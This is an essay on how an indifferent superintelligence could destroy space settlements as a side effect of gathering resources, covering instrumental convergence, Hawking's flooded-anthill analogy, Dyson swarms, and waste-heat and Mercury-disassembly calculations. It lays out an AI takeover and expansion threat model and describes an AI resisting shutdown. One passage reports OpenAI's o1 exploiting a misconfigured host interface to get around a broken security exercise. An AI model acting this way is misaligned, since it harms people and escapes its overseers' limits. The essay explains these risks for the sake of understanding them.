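# How an indifferent superintelligence could destroy space settlements without targeting them

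## What incidental destruction means and why a superintelligence might expand

A superintelligence is an AI system, or a group of AI systems, far more capable than humanity at planning, science and engineering. Some people hope that space settlements, which are permanent communities on other planets or moons, in free-flying habitats or at other stars, would survive a disaster on Earth. A superintelligence could destroy those settlements too, without hating or targeting them. It could gather energy and material on a large scale for its own purposes and so take away what the settlers need to live, much as a dam drowns an anthill in the valley behind it.

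The argument has five steps:

1. A superintelligence takes effective control, so that no government or rival machine can stop what it builds.
2. More energy and matter would help it reach its goals, almost whatever they are.
3. Most energy and matter lies beyond Earth, so it expands into the solar system and perhaps further.
4. Its goals give no weight, for or against, to whether people live. Such a system is indifferent.
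5. Its construction work therefore removes something that settlements cannot do without, such as sunlight, a tolerable temperature or the ground under them.

The later steps matter only if the first one holds, and that is disputed. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that superintelligence would kill everyone. A reviewer for Lawfare listed three questions the book does not settle, including whether a misaligned AI (one with goals its makers did not intend and would reject) would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

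The fourth step draws on the orthogonality thesis from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which is that a system's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its goals could be. One of his examples is a machine whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom presented the thesis as a claim about what is possible, and added that simple goals would be easier to build than anything like human values. The step requires complete indifference, because a system with even a slight regard for people might accept the small sacrifice needed to spare them.

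### The counterfactual test

Destruction is incidental when the plan that caused it would have been the same if the settlement had not existed. For example, a superintelligence's machines might dig up a Martian crater that contains a city. If they would have arrived on the same day and dug the same pits in an empty crater, the city's destruction was incidental. If anything in the plan would have been different, such as a detour, a missile or a jammed radio link, the city's existence affected the plan.

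Incidental destruction contrasts most clearly with deliberate elimination, in which a system destroys a settlement because the settlement exists. A superintelligence might do this, for instance, because people who have built one superintelligence could build a second that competes with the first. Bostrom argued that even a system whose only goal was to calculate the decimals of pi would often have a reason to eliminate potential threats.

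A single plan can include both targeted and incidental destruction. Yudkowsky and Soares's book includes a story about an AI named Sable. According to the summary in I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review*, Sable engineers a virus that causes widespread cancer, so that people come to depend on treatments that AI designs. The virus would serve no purpose without people to infect. The story ends with fusion plants multiplying until the oceans boil and the planet is too hot for people, though not for factories, which would have happened even if Earth had been empty.

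Discussions of indifference often fail to distinguish three relations between a superintelligence and a settlement in its path. In one, the system never notices the settlement. This could happen to a small habitat inside an asteroid that an automated mining craft has assessed only for nickel. It is unlikely to happen to a city, because any survey good enough to plan the mining of a planet would detect the city's heat and radio traffic.

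More plausibly, the system detects the settlement and disregards it. Its maps show the settlement, perhaps with an accurate count of the inhabitants, but that number does not affect its decisions. The settlers would gain nothing by sending a distress call, because the system has already recorded that they are there.

Or the system may use the settlement's own matter. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that the AI neither hates nor loves people, who are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else". He restated the point as an opportunity cost in a later exchange published by the economist Bryan Caplan (2016). A machine that exists to make paperclips could make some of them out of you, so it would have fewer paperclips if it left you alive.

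Using people as material makes them a means to the system's end, which is different from killing them as a side effect. Suppose the settlers all left before the machines arrived and took everything with them. A system that had disregarded them would lose nothing. One that would have used their atoms would have to find replacements, and one that saw them as rivals would benefit from their departure.

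Under the counterfactual test, using people and their cities as material is incidental destruction in some cases but not others. If machines make a detour to strip a city of its refined metal, the destruction is not incidental, even without hostility, because they would not have gone there if the ground had been bare. If they smelt a whole planet, the city's destruction is incidental, because they would have done the same without it. Human bodies would add almost nothing to the material available, since a million people weigh about 70,000 tonnes and Mars weighs about 6.4 × 10²⁰ tonnes. Yudkowsky's line about human atoms is therefore a poor guide to the danger for settlements in space. The sunlight and ground that settlers depend on would be far more useful to such a project than their bodies.

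### Why very different goals favour gathering resources

Goals that sound harmless can still give a system reasons to collect energy and matter. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will show certain tendencies, which he called drives, unless their designers explicitly counteract them. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk from March 2008, he gave the example of a robot built to play chess. The robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so it will act to prevent that. It will also try to break into other machines, copy itself, and acquire space, time, energy and matter, because having more of these helps with almost any goal. Its goal of playing chess includes no concern for anyone it hurts along the way.

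Bostrom developed the same idea but found the word "drive" unhelpful because it suggests a felt urge. He pointed out that nobody has a drive to fill out a tax return, yet people with all sorts of aims do it because failing to do so would get in the way of those aims. His instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate aims raise the chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

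Bostrom also considered the suspicion that a machine with no social life, and so no status to gain from wealth, would stop acquiring resources once it had enough computers to run on. He thought this was wrong for two reasons. First, mature technology can turn raw matter and energy to almost any end, including faster computation, backup systems and defences, and such projects could easily use up more than one planet. Second, resources become much easier to acquire. Once a spacecraft can copy itself, building and launching one that works is enough to reach a large part of the observable universe, so even a marginal gain is worth the effort. In Bostrom's example, a system that cares only about what happens on its home planet would still have reason to harvest the rest of the cosmos, to compute better uses for the planet and to keep strengthening the defences around it.

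In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called the outcome infrastructure profusion. *Superintelligence 12* (Katja Grace, 2014) summarises it as an AI redirecting most resources to infrastructure for some goal, at humanity's expense. A goal with an apparent stopping point does not prevent this. Suppose a system's only goal is that ten paperclips exist. It makes ten and counts them, but its sensors could be faulty, so it can be only, say, 99.9999 per cent sure. Counting again would make it slightly more certain, and better instruments would help slightly more. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but still more than stopping would.

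When Bostrom gave the same example with 32 paperclips, he added the condition that the extra checking must not require the agent to give up anything it cares about. The argument would fail for a goal that penalized energy use or expired after an hour. Grace likewise noted that large investments in infrastructure are less attractive to an agent that is averse to risk, has a short time horizon or has goals that take few resources to fulfil. Competition could also limit expansion, since a latecomer may find that others have already taken everything within reach. Bostrom admitted that nobody fully understands how a superintelligence would behave if it suspected that others like it existed.

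In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test the thesis, asking which choices rationality alone would favour for an agent with randomly selected desires. He found biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping one's present desires, and making choices that leave more choices open later, but no better than even odds that the agent would choose to acquire resources. That result depends heavily on how his models represent a choice, since Bostrom's claim is about getting into a better position to act later. If a system can turn energy into nearly anything, having more energy keeps more options open, so Gallow's third bias would favour collecting it. The thesis looks reasonable for agents with long-range goals and mature technology, but it remains unproven for agents in general.

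### The doubt that a system might want little

A superintelligence might not want very much. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in a passage that Grace quotes, complained that stories of AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, when being smart is not the same as wanting something. Omohundro and Bostrom can accept that distinction, since the chess robot has no lust for power. But their argument requires a goal that more resources would always serve a little better, and a system with modest goals might not have one.

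In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky replied with the case of an AI that escapes into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothers nobody. He argued that OpenAI would call that AI a failure and build another, and that if OpenAI stopped, Meta or some other company would continue. Some people retire after their first million, but others still become billionaires. Similarly, one ambitious AI is enough to enclose the Sun, even if many others are content with less.

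He also argued that training for difficult work produces tenacity. In 2024 OpenAI tested its o1 model on a computer security exercise, but the program the model was supposed to break into failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a misconfigured control interface on the host machine, and used it to launch a new copy of the program with a command that printed the secret it had to find.

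Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Can we just make it lazy?*, part of the online supplement to their book, that even a lazy system is unsafe, because the easiest way for it to finish a job may be to build a harder-working mind and hand the job over. In another entry, *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, they grant that a large international effort could train a model to stop early, but they predict that this would be a superficial fix that would not hold up if the model became superintelligent.

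The point about replacement rests on ordinary commercial behaviour and is hard to dismiss, although Yudkowsky allows for one exception, a treaty that shuts down the development of superintelligence everywhere. But it does not establish the whole conclusion. Developers select for persistence at the tasks that customers set, and a system that works persistently on a cancer drug does not necessarily have a use for the entire output of the Sun. Yudkowsky conjectures that training probably leaves a system with a jumble of goals, at least one of which will always gain a little from another unit of energy. Nobody has been able to test that on a superintelligence. The claim that one ambitious system is enough also assumes that existing, less ambitious systems would not stop it.

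### Why the Sun is the prize

Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 1.8 × 10¹³ watts. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly 21 trillion times as much. At its present rate, humanity would take about 670,000 years to use the energy the Sun releases in one second. Earth intercepts about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, and nearly all the rest goes into empty space. Even fusing all the deuterium (heavy hydrogen) in Earth's oceans would yield only about 1.6 × 10³¹ joules, which the Sun puts out in half a day.

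A superintelligence could capture a star's light by building a Dyson swarm, a very large number of separate collectors that orbit the star and together absorb much or all of its output. The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed the idea in 1960 and later clarified that he did not mean a solid shell, which he considered mechanically impossible.

Planetary disassembly would supply the raw material for the collectors. Machines would mine a planet and launch what they extracted into space until the planet was gone. Mercury is a common candidate because it is small, rich in metal and close to the Sun. Collectors already in orbit could power further mining.

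Star lifting means removing matter from a star, usually with energy from the star's light. The Sun holds more than 99.8 per cent of the solar system's mass, so a builder that had used up every planet would still have nearly all of that mass left to mine. *On Eating the Sun*, an essay that predicts the Sun will be consumed within 10,000 years, gives competition as one motive. It argues that rivals have a strong incentive to turn the Sun into machines quickly, because whoever has more machines has the advantage.

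A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself, and other machines, from material it finds at its destination. Many writers call it a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who studied self-copying machines. Each probe that arrives can launch more, so one success could start a chain. Bostrom expected the result to be a rough sphere of infrastructure centred on the home planet, with its edge moving outward at some fraction of the speed of light.

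## The comparison with an anthill flooded by a dam

The best-known illustration of incidental destruction comes from the physicist Stephen Hawking, who answered written questions about AI on Reddit in October 2015. *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reprinted the answers. One question came from a teacher whose students had picked up the idea that dangerous AI means evil AI. Hawking replied, "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence." He added that someone in charge of a hydroelectric project probably doesn't hate ants, but if the reservoir will cover an anthill, "too bad for the ants".

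The teacher had suggested that AI is dangerous in the same way as any complicated software, because it behaves unpredictably in unusual cases. Hawking's dam illustrates a different danger, since nothing malfunctions and the ants drown because the engineers fill the reservoir as planned.

### Earlier and later versions

Writers had compared people to insects in this way long before Hawking did. In *The 21st. Century Artilect*, the AI researcher Hugo de Garis (1990) argued that nobody could be sure how much cleverer machines would treat people, and pointed out that people have "no qualms about killing mosquitos or cattle". His book *The Artilect War* (2001) describes people treading on ants during a walk in the forest and swatting mosquitoes, and warns that human survival might be "a matter of supreme indifference" to the machines.

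The counterfactual test separates those two examples. A person swats a mosquito because it is there, but the walker would have taken the same path through a forest without ants. De Garis often meant something closer to the mosquito example. In an article he wrote for Times Higher Education around the end of 1999, he warns of artificial brains that "may decide to exterminate us" and doesn't mention ants.

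It is unclear whether Hawking or Tegmark first thought of the anthill comparison. Tegmark told almost the same story as Hawking in *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, an interview for the October 2015 issue of Scientific American. Hawking sat on the scientific advisory board of Tegmark's organisation, the Future of Life Institute, so either could have heard it from the other. In Tegmark's version, the person in charge discovers the anthill just before turning on the water and goes ahead anyway. In *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half*, a 2017 Undark essay by Robert Hart, the engineers "don't care or even notice". A city on Mars would be like Tegmark's anthill, since no competent survey would miss it.

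Later speakers replaced the dam with other construction projects. In a 2016 TED talk, the writer Sam Harris said that people step over ants on the pavement but destroy them to put up a building. He argued that machines, conscious or not, could treat people with the same disregard. A blog post about the talk, Conscious Entities' *It's not Intelligence* (2016), objected that Harris treated intelligence as a single yardstick. Elon Musk used a road in the 2018 documentary *Do You Trust This Computer?* He argued that an AI need not be evil to destroy humanity, just as road builders who plough through an anthill need not hate ants. Hawking's own wording reappeared later that year, after his death, in a newspaper extract that YHouse's *Symbiotic AI* (2018) quoted.

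### What the dam proves

Hawking's story illustrates how a powerful system could do people great harm without hating them. The ants die because the engineers can carry out their plan whatever the ants do, and because the valley can't hold both a reservoir and an anthill. An unstated premise is that the engineers don't care enough about ants to move the dam.

The comparison doesn't explain why a machine would want the valley. Hawking took that explanation from Omohundro, whom he cited in two other answers, and warned that a machine's drive to acquire resources "can cause problems for humans whose resources get taken away". The comparison therefore depends on the argument that a machine would expand, but doesn't support it.

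### How ants and other species have fared

Ants as a group have survived human construction well. In *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth* (2022), Patrick Schultheiss and colleagues combined 489 studies and estimated that about 20 quadrillion ants are alive at any one time, roughly 2.5 million for every person. Together they contain about 12 million tonnes of carbon, more than all wild birds and mammals combined. Anyone who uses the comparison to predict human extinction has to explain why so many ants remain after thousands of years of ploughing and building.

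Hawking was talking about humanity as a whole, but his comparison fits a single settlement better than it fits a species. The settlement corresponds to the anthill, and the survival of ants elsewhere does not help the ones under the reservoir.

Many species with narrower needs have done much worse than ants. The 2019 global assessment by IPBES, an intergovernmental body that reviews biodiversity research, estimated that around a million animal and plant species face extinction. It found that changes in land use, such as clearing forest for farms, had done the most damage to nature on land and in fresh water since 1970, followed by direct exploitation, which includes hunting, fishing and logging. In the oceans, direct exploitation, mainly fishing, had done the most damage.

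The ranking depends on how researchers classify the threats. Sean Maxwell and colleagues, in *The ravages of guns, nets and bulldozers* (2016), examined 8,688 species that the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) listed as threatened or near threatened. Overexploitation affected 72 per cent of them and agriculture 62 per cent, with many species facing both. But overexploitation included logging, which affected 4,049 species, while hunting affected only 1,680. Loggers want the trees, and owls lose their habitat as a side effect, so the overexploitation figure includes habitat loss as well as direct killing.

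Céline Bellard and colleagues found in *Alien species as a driver of recent extinctions* (2016) that introduced species were the most common threat associated with vertebrate extinctions since 1500. Sailors who accidentally brought rats to an island had no hostility toward its flightless birds. Some campaigns were hostile, such as the one against thylacines, striped marsupial predators that farmers blamed for killing sheep. The Tasmanian government paid more than 2,000 bounties on them between 1888 and 1909. Overall, though, the human record strongly supports the claim that one species can wipe out another without hating it.

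### The toad below the Kihansi dam

One well-documented case closely resembles Hawking's example, except that the dam dried out a habitat instead of flooding it. The Kihansi spray toad, a yellow toad less than three centimetres long, lived on about two hectares of a gorge in Tanzania, where a waterfall kept the ground wet with spray. Biologists discovered it in 1996, after work had begun on a 180-megawatt hydroelectric project upstream.

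By 2000 the project was diverting about 90 per cent of the river away from the waterfall. Conservationists flew 499 toads to zoos in the United States late that year, and engineers installed sprinklers in the gorge to imitate the lost spray. A count in June 2003 suggested a wild population of about 21,000, but in January 2004 observers found only three toads. The IUCN declared the species extinct in the wild in 2009. Conservationists began returning toads bred in zoos to the gorge in 2012.

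The loss of spray was probably not the only cause, since a fungal disease reached the gorge at about the time of the collapse and pesticides from upstream may have contributed. Nobody involved wanted to harm the toads. The planners wanted electricity and chose the site before anyone knew the species existed.

A settlement would be more like these toads than like ants, because it would occupy one small place and depend on a few physical conditions that somebody else's project could take away. But people were willing to pay for sprinklers and zoo places for the toads, and the victims of an indifferent system would have no such help.

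### How a settlement differs from an anthill

The comparison understates the danger to space settlements in one respect, because ants recover from local disasters more easily than settlers could. Ant colonies are numerous, and a mature colony releases winged queens that can found nests elsewhere, so neighbouring ants eventually reoccupy cleared ground. Fire ants can survive a flood by linking their bodies into a floating raft. Settlers on Mars could not walk to the next valley and start again, because they would depend on machines for air, warmth and water.

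The comparison also understates how far a superintelligence's projects might reach. Even farmland and city streets have air and temperatures that suit many ants. A dam leaves the surrounding hills dry, but a complete Dyson swarm would be like a reservoir that covered every valley.

Human builders sometimes change their plans for the sake of other species. In 1978 the US Supreme Court stopped work on the nearly finished Tellico Dam in Tennessee to protect the snail darter, a small fish. The project was delayed until the next year, when Congress exempted the dam from the Endangered Species Act and the reservoir was filled. Some people extend their concern to insects. Carlsmith's *Killing the ants* describes everyday life as involving harm that people don't intend, and argues that they should face it honestly. An indifferent system would by definition have no such concern. Whether a real superintelligence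 might have a trace of kindness, and whether a trace would be enough, is a separate dispute.

Other differences favour people. Ants can't read a surveyor's map, whereas settlers could notice sunlight fading and calculate when their power would run out. That warning would help only if they could leave or adapt. Even then, they might not understand everything that was happening. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines that ants have put humans to work for them. In one scenario, the humans get so much satisfaction from killing anteaters that they breed anteaters on farms and release them beside ant colonies. The ants could never have predicted this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards. Conitzer suggests that people may be just as unable to understand what a superintelligence does to them.

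He also acknowledges that the analogy fails in an important way. Ants had no part in designing human minds, but people would build the first superintelligence or the systems that led to it, so they would have a chance to influence what it cared about. This may be humanity's greatest advantage over the ants, but it is gone by the time an indifferent system has taken control.

### Whether people could trade

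People can also bargain, which might give a superintelligence a reason to keep them alive even if it didn't care about them. A common reply is that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, argues that most people who say this misunderstand why, because they assume that ants have nothing to offer or that people could take whatever ants have. Ants could do useful work that nobody can take by force, such as cleaning the insides of pipes or carrying glue into small cracks.

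Grace estimates a wage for the ants. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar, so she allows $5 to tempt them away from foraging. If a colony of meat ants takes three weeks to strip 1.5 kilograms of meat from a carcass, it moves about 70 grams a day, which is more than the 50 grams of crumbs she guesses are on the floor of a small cafeteria. Human cleaners cost about $35 an hour, so the ants might be cheaper.

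Grace argues that people don't hire ants because they can't tell ants what they want or promise them payment. Ants may also lack the memory needed to keep an agreement. If communication were possible, even a simple deal would help both sides. The ants would leave the house in exchange for a plate of honey in the garden. A superintelligence could communicate with people, so this obstacle to trade would disappear.

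De Garis was more pessimistic about communication, comparing a vastly superior machine trying to talk to a person with a person trying to talk to a rock. But Grace points out that two sides can strike a useful bargain without sharing all their ideas. An offer like "Go over there and we won't kill you" would be enough. She is right, since a system could be far beyond human understanding in most respects and still make a simple offer.

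The harder question is whether the offer would be worth making. Grace concedes that ants can do many things that people can't, whereas AI may eventually do everything that people do. The economic principle of comparative advantage offers a partial answer. Even if one side is better at every task, it can gain by leaving some work to the other and concentrating on what it does best. However, the principle does not guarantee that the weaker side will earn enough to live on.

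In *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), the economic historian Gregory Clark reports that England had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924, after engines had taken over much of their work. Clark observes that employers would always have kept the horses on at some wage, but that wage no longer covered their feed. Similarly, settlers might still be able to do useful work for a superintelligence, but if its machines could do more with the same power and ground, it would lose by keeping the settlers alive to do that work. Comparative advantage also assumes that the stronger side can't just take what it wants.

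Grace's plate of honey example has a different problem. The homeowner would give the ants honey to leave because they are a nuisance. If a settlement's destruction is purely incidental, the settlement is not a nuisance to the system, so the settlers would have nothing to offer by moving away. They could bargain over leaving only if their presence made the system's work harder, for example if its machines had to clear the city's rubble before they could dig.

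Trade therefore looks most promising early on, while a superintelligence still needs factories and power stations that people run. Grace expects that people might remain useful in some niches for a while after AI becomes very powerful. By the time a system can take a planet apart with its own machines, it may need little that people could sell it.

### Why the comparison gives no probability

Many of the critics Undark quoted in 2017 objected that superintelligence was too remote to worry about. They noted that the AI of the time was good only at specific tasks, such as winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!* or driving. AI systems have since become far more general, so that point no longer supports the objection. Hart replied that Bostrom's argument depended on superintelligence being possible and on the need to prepare in advance, not on when it would arrive.

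The flooded anthill is one realistic example, so it can show that harm without malice is possible but not how often it would happen. The choice of example also affects how likely disaster seems. Beekeepers look after their bees, and governments pay rangers to guard mountain gorillas, so someone who started with those cases would expect a gentler future. Collecting more examples would not establish how likely disaster is, because the stronger side in all of them is human. A superintelligence might not share people's evolved sympathies or limited reach.

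## A settlement on a planet used for industry and then taken apart

If a superintelligence's machines landed on the Moon or Mars and started building factories near a town, they could destroy the town without touching it, because the energy they used would turn into heat and warm the ground.

### Waste heat

A planet can lose heat to space only by radiating it. The rate at which it radiates heat rises with the fourth power of its temperature in kelvins (K). A kelvin is the same size as a Celsius degree, but the Kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, so water freezes at 273 K. If machines release extra heat, the planet warms until it radiates heat as fast as it gains it.

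Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, express this as a formula. If *q* is the extra heat as a fraction of the sunlight the planet absorbs, the surface temperature rises from *T₀* to

*T* = *T₀* × (1 + *q*)^(1/4)

Earth's average surface temperature is 288 K, and it absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. Adding 1 per cent more heat would multiply the temperature by the fourth root of 1.01, or about 1.0025, warming Earth by 0.7 K. Larger amounts of heat would have the following effects.

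| Extra heat, as a share of absorbed sunlight | Power (watts) | Multiple of humanity's present use | Average surface temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | about 70 | 288.7 K (16 °C) |
| 10% | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ | about 700 | 295 K (22 °C) |
| 100% | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | about 7,000 | 342 K (69 °C) |
| 1,000% | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | about 70,000 | 524 K (251 °C) |

Balbi and Lingam consider three dangerous levels of warming. A rapid warming of 6 K might be enough to collapse global biodiversity, 12 K could make large regions uninhabitable for people and most other mammals, and at about 42 K the planet could start losing its water. By their simple formula, the planet would reach these levels if the extra heat equalled 9, 18 and 72 per cent of the sunlight it absorbs. They find that energy use growing by 1 per cent a year would end habitability within about 1,000 years. The formula seems to underestimate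 warming, since it gives 0.36 K for a case in which detailed climate simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 K.

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate how long waste heat would take to raise Earth's surface from 288 K to the boiling point of water. Their formula gives about 310 years if energy demand grows by 3 per cent a year and 62 years at 15 per cent, a rate they think AI could cause.

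Solar power generated on the planet adds less heat, because the sunlight would arrive anyway. But dark panels absorb light that the ground would have reflected, and covering the whole Earth with perfectly black ones would warm it by about 27 K. A builder that wanted more power than these panels could supply would have to beam it in from space or release it from nuclear fuel, and all of that power would become extra heat.

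Mars is cold, so its settlers might welcome the first stages of warming. The planet absorbs about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ watts of sunlight and averages roughly 210 K. Another 3 × 10¹⁶ watts of heat would bring the average to the melting point of ice, and buildings on frozen ground would start to sink. With 4 × 10¹⁶ watts of added heat, Mars would be as warm as Earth is now, and with 1.4 × 10¹⁷ watts its average temperature would reach the boiling point of water, 373 K. The town could run refrigerators for a time, but they would need more power with every degree because they would have to release their heat into hotter surroundings.

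The settlers' warning time depends on how fast the industry grows. Waste heat equal to 1 per cent of Mars's absorbed sunlight would warm the planet by half a degree, which careful settlers could measure. Heating the planet to the boiling point of water would take about 900 times as much waste heat, or roughly ten doublings. The settlers would have about ten years if the factories doubled in number every year, and about ten months if they doubled every month.

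These averages assume that heat spreads evenly. The Moon has no air to carry it and Mars has very little, so a town far from the factories would stay cooler than average until the industry came closer.

### The plan for taking Mercury apart

The best-known estimate of how quickly machines could dismantle a planet comes from Armstrong and Sandberg (2013). *Eternity in six hours* proposes building a Dyson swarm out of Mercury to power the launch of probes to other galaxies.

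Mercury's gravitational binding energy, which is the energy needed to pull all of its material apart against its own gravity, is 1.80 × 10³⁰ joules. The Sun emits that much in about 80 minutes, but the builders would start with almost no means of collecting it. Armstrong and Sandberg made five assumptions:

1. The first power source is one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface.
2. Collectors turn a third of the sunlight they catch into power delivered to Mercury.
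3. A tenth of that power launches material into space. The rest breaks chemical bonds, reprocesses material or goes to waste.
4. Making collectors from the material and putting them in the right orbit takes five years.
5. Half of the planet's material is suitable for collectors.

The new collectors send power back to Mercury, which the machines use to launch material for more collectors. Sunlight at Mercury's distance carries about 9,000 watts per square metre, so in the first round, the first square kilometre of collectors delivers 3 gigawatts, of which 0.3 gigawatts goes to launching. Each kilogram needs about 9 megajoules to escape, so the machines launch 33 kilograms a second, or 5.3 million tonnes in five years. Half of that, at the planned 3.9 kilograms per square metre, makes about 670 square kilometres of collectors.

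The second round therefore starts with roughly 670 times as much power. Six rounds of such growth would more than cover a sphere around the Sun at Mercury's distance, which has an area of 42 quadrillion square kilometres. In Armstrong and Sandberg's own model, taking Mercury apart takes 31 years and 85 days. Most of the mass leaves in the last four years, so the planet's size changes little in the first 27.

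An early objection was that the project would take too much energy. World of Weird Things' *why we won't build a dyson sphere soon* (2012) describes critics of a similar proposal who calculated that a swarm would need more than a century to collect as much energy as dismantling Mercury would take. The post notes that they left out the feedback. Their figure was also far too high, since a complete swarm with one-third efficiency would collect Mercury's binding energy in about four hours.

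### How the doubling time sets the date

An array that starts at one square kilometre needs about 55 doublings to reach 42 quadrillion square kilometres. The doubling time matters far more than the starting size, since starting with 1,000 square kilometres saves only ten doublings. Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions imply a doubling time of about six and a half months.

Other estimates of how fast automated industry could grow vary widely. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) uses data on US industry to argue that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. At that rate, 55 doublings would take about 55 years. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) describes another analysis by Binder, of a simple solar power system that robots could build and that might double in weeks. With a doubling time of three weeks, the swarm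 would take a little over three years. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* suggests that the supply of physical labour could eventually double in days or weeks.

None of these figures comes from an industry that has to move its products between orbits. Mercury takes 88 days to orbit the Sun, so a swarm would probably struggle to double every few days, however fast its factories were. Epoch AI complains that people often argue about how capable AI will become but rarely work out how hard a Dyson sphere would be to build. The dates are therefore rough, and the difference between three years and 55 could decide whether any settlers had time to leave.

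### Whether the machines would melt first

A more serious objection is that Mercury could not get rid of the heat. The blogger thequantummilkman calculated in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* that if all of the Sun's output went to Mercury and became heat there, the surface would have to reach about 97,000 K to radiate it away.

That overstates the problem, because material takes five years to process into collectors. When the last of Mercury left the ground, most of the planet's material would not yet be collectors, so the power available would be nearer 10²⁴ watts, less than 1 per cent of the Sun's output. If all of that became heat on the planet, the surface would still reach about 22,000 K, nearly four times the temperature of the Sun's surface. Processing most of the material in orbit would help, but not nearly enough.

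The objection implies a limit on how fast Mercury could be dismantled. The most heat-resistant material thequantummilkman could find melts at about 4,000 K, while the iron and rock that make up Mercury melt at around 2,000 K and boil at around 3,000 K. If one joule became heat at the surface for every joule used to lift material, dismantling Mercury would take about 50 years with the ground at 4,000 K, 170 years at 3,000 K, 850 years at 2,000 K and nearly 14,000 years at 1,000 K.

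Heat in the planet's interior is a further difficulty. Armstrong and Sandberg acknowledged that the machines might have trouble cooling Mercury's core as they exposed it, but suggested that the core's heat could also be a source of power. Others have proposed storing waste heat inside the planet, to which thequantummilkman replied that the Sun's full output would warm all of Mercury by more than 1 K every second, even if the heat spread evenly. It wouldn't spread evenly, because rock conducts heat so slowly that it would travel only about 25 metres down in ten years.

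There may be ways around the limit. thequantummilkman considers holding radiators above the ground on rings that circle the planet, and using large orbiting scoops to catch rock that the machines throw a few hundred metres up. Another idea is to heat the planet until it boils away, since iron atoms at 97,000 K move faster than Mercury's escape velocity. Nobody has shown that any of these sketches would work at this scale.

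The objection is good, and the 31-year figure is probably too short for a project that uses the whole of Mercury. But the limit depends on how much heat launch equipment can withstand, and people can withstand much less. A system that extended its work by thousands of years to keep the ground at 1,000 K would still kill everyone living there.

### Mars removed in ten years

The same method gives a rough idea of what would happen to a town on Mars. If Mars had uniform density, its binding energy would be three-fifths of *GM²/R*, or about 4.9 × 10³⁰ joules, where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* is the planet's mass (6.42 × 10²³ kilograms) and *R* is its radius (3,396 kilometres).

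Suppose machines take Mars apart over ten years at constant power. Ten years is 3.16 × 10⁸ seconds, so lifting the material takes about 1.55 × 10²² watts. Suppose also that heat equal to only 1 per cent of this, or 1.55 × 10²⁰ watts, appears at the surface. Mars has a surface area of 1.45 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so each square metre must radiate 1.07 million watts, nearly 800 times the strength of sunlight at Earth. A perfect radiator would do this at about 2,080 K, which is hot enough to melt rock.

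The calculation assumes that the heat spreads evenly and that no radiators stand above the ground. The 1 per cent is very generous to the settlers, since nine-tenths of the power in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan is used for things other than launching. But the temperature doesn't depend much on this share, because it rises only with the fourth root of the heat. If the share were a hundred times smaller, the ground would still reach about 660 K. To keep Mars at an average of 300 K, or 27 °C, the machines could let only about three millionths of the lifting energy become heat on the ground. If 1 per cent became heat, they would have to spread the work over about 31,000 years to stay at that temperature.

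Moving the town underground would not save it. A hundred metres of rock would hold back the heat for decades, but at this pace the machines would lower the whole surface of Mars by nearly 190 metres a day at the start.

Real machines would have to build up to full power. If their industry doubled every year and the 1 per cent figure held, the average ground temperature would pass the boiling point of water before they had lifted a ten-thousandth of the planet. Heat would therefore kill the townspeople many years before Mars was gone, unless the digging reached them first.

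### Which worlds the machines would mine first

A builder choosing where to mine would care about how much material a body holds, how much of it is useful and how much energy each kilogram needs to escape. The masses and escape energies below come from *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (Harry, 2026). The last column applies the speed limit from the Mercury objection, assuming that the ground is at 2,000 K and that as much energy becomes heat as goes into lifting the material.

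| Body | Mass (kg) | Energy to escape (MJ per kg) | Metal | Shortest time to dismantle at 2,000 K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid belt | 2 × 10²¹ | about 0 | Varies, and some asteroids are mostly metal | About 1 year for Ceres, the largest |
| Moon | 7 × 10²² | 3 | Very small iron core, with aluminium and iron in the surface rock | About 115 years |
| Mercury | 3 × 10²³ | 9 | About 70% of the planet, mostly in the core | About 850 years |
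| Mars | 6 × 10²³ | 13 | Iron-rich crust and an iron core | About 1,200 years |
| Earth | 6 × 10²⁴ | 63 | Iron core with about a third of the mass | About 15,000 years |

Small bodies are easier to mine and cool. Asteroids have almost no gravity to overcome, but the whole belt contains less than 1 per cent as much material as Mercury, and sunlight there is much weaker. Mercury has plenty of iron, but it is hard to reach. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (Smith, 2021) gives the iron content of the crust as 1 per cent on Mercury and 14 per cent on Mars. The first collectors on Mercury would probably have to use aluminium, magnesium and silicon, which are plentiful on its surface.

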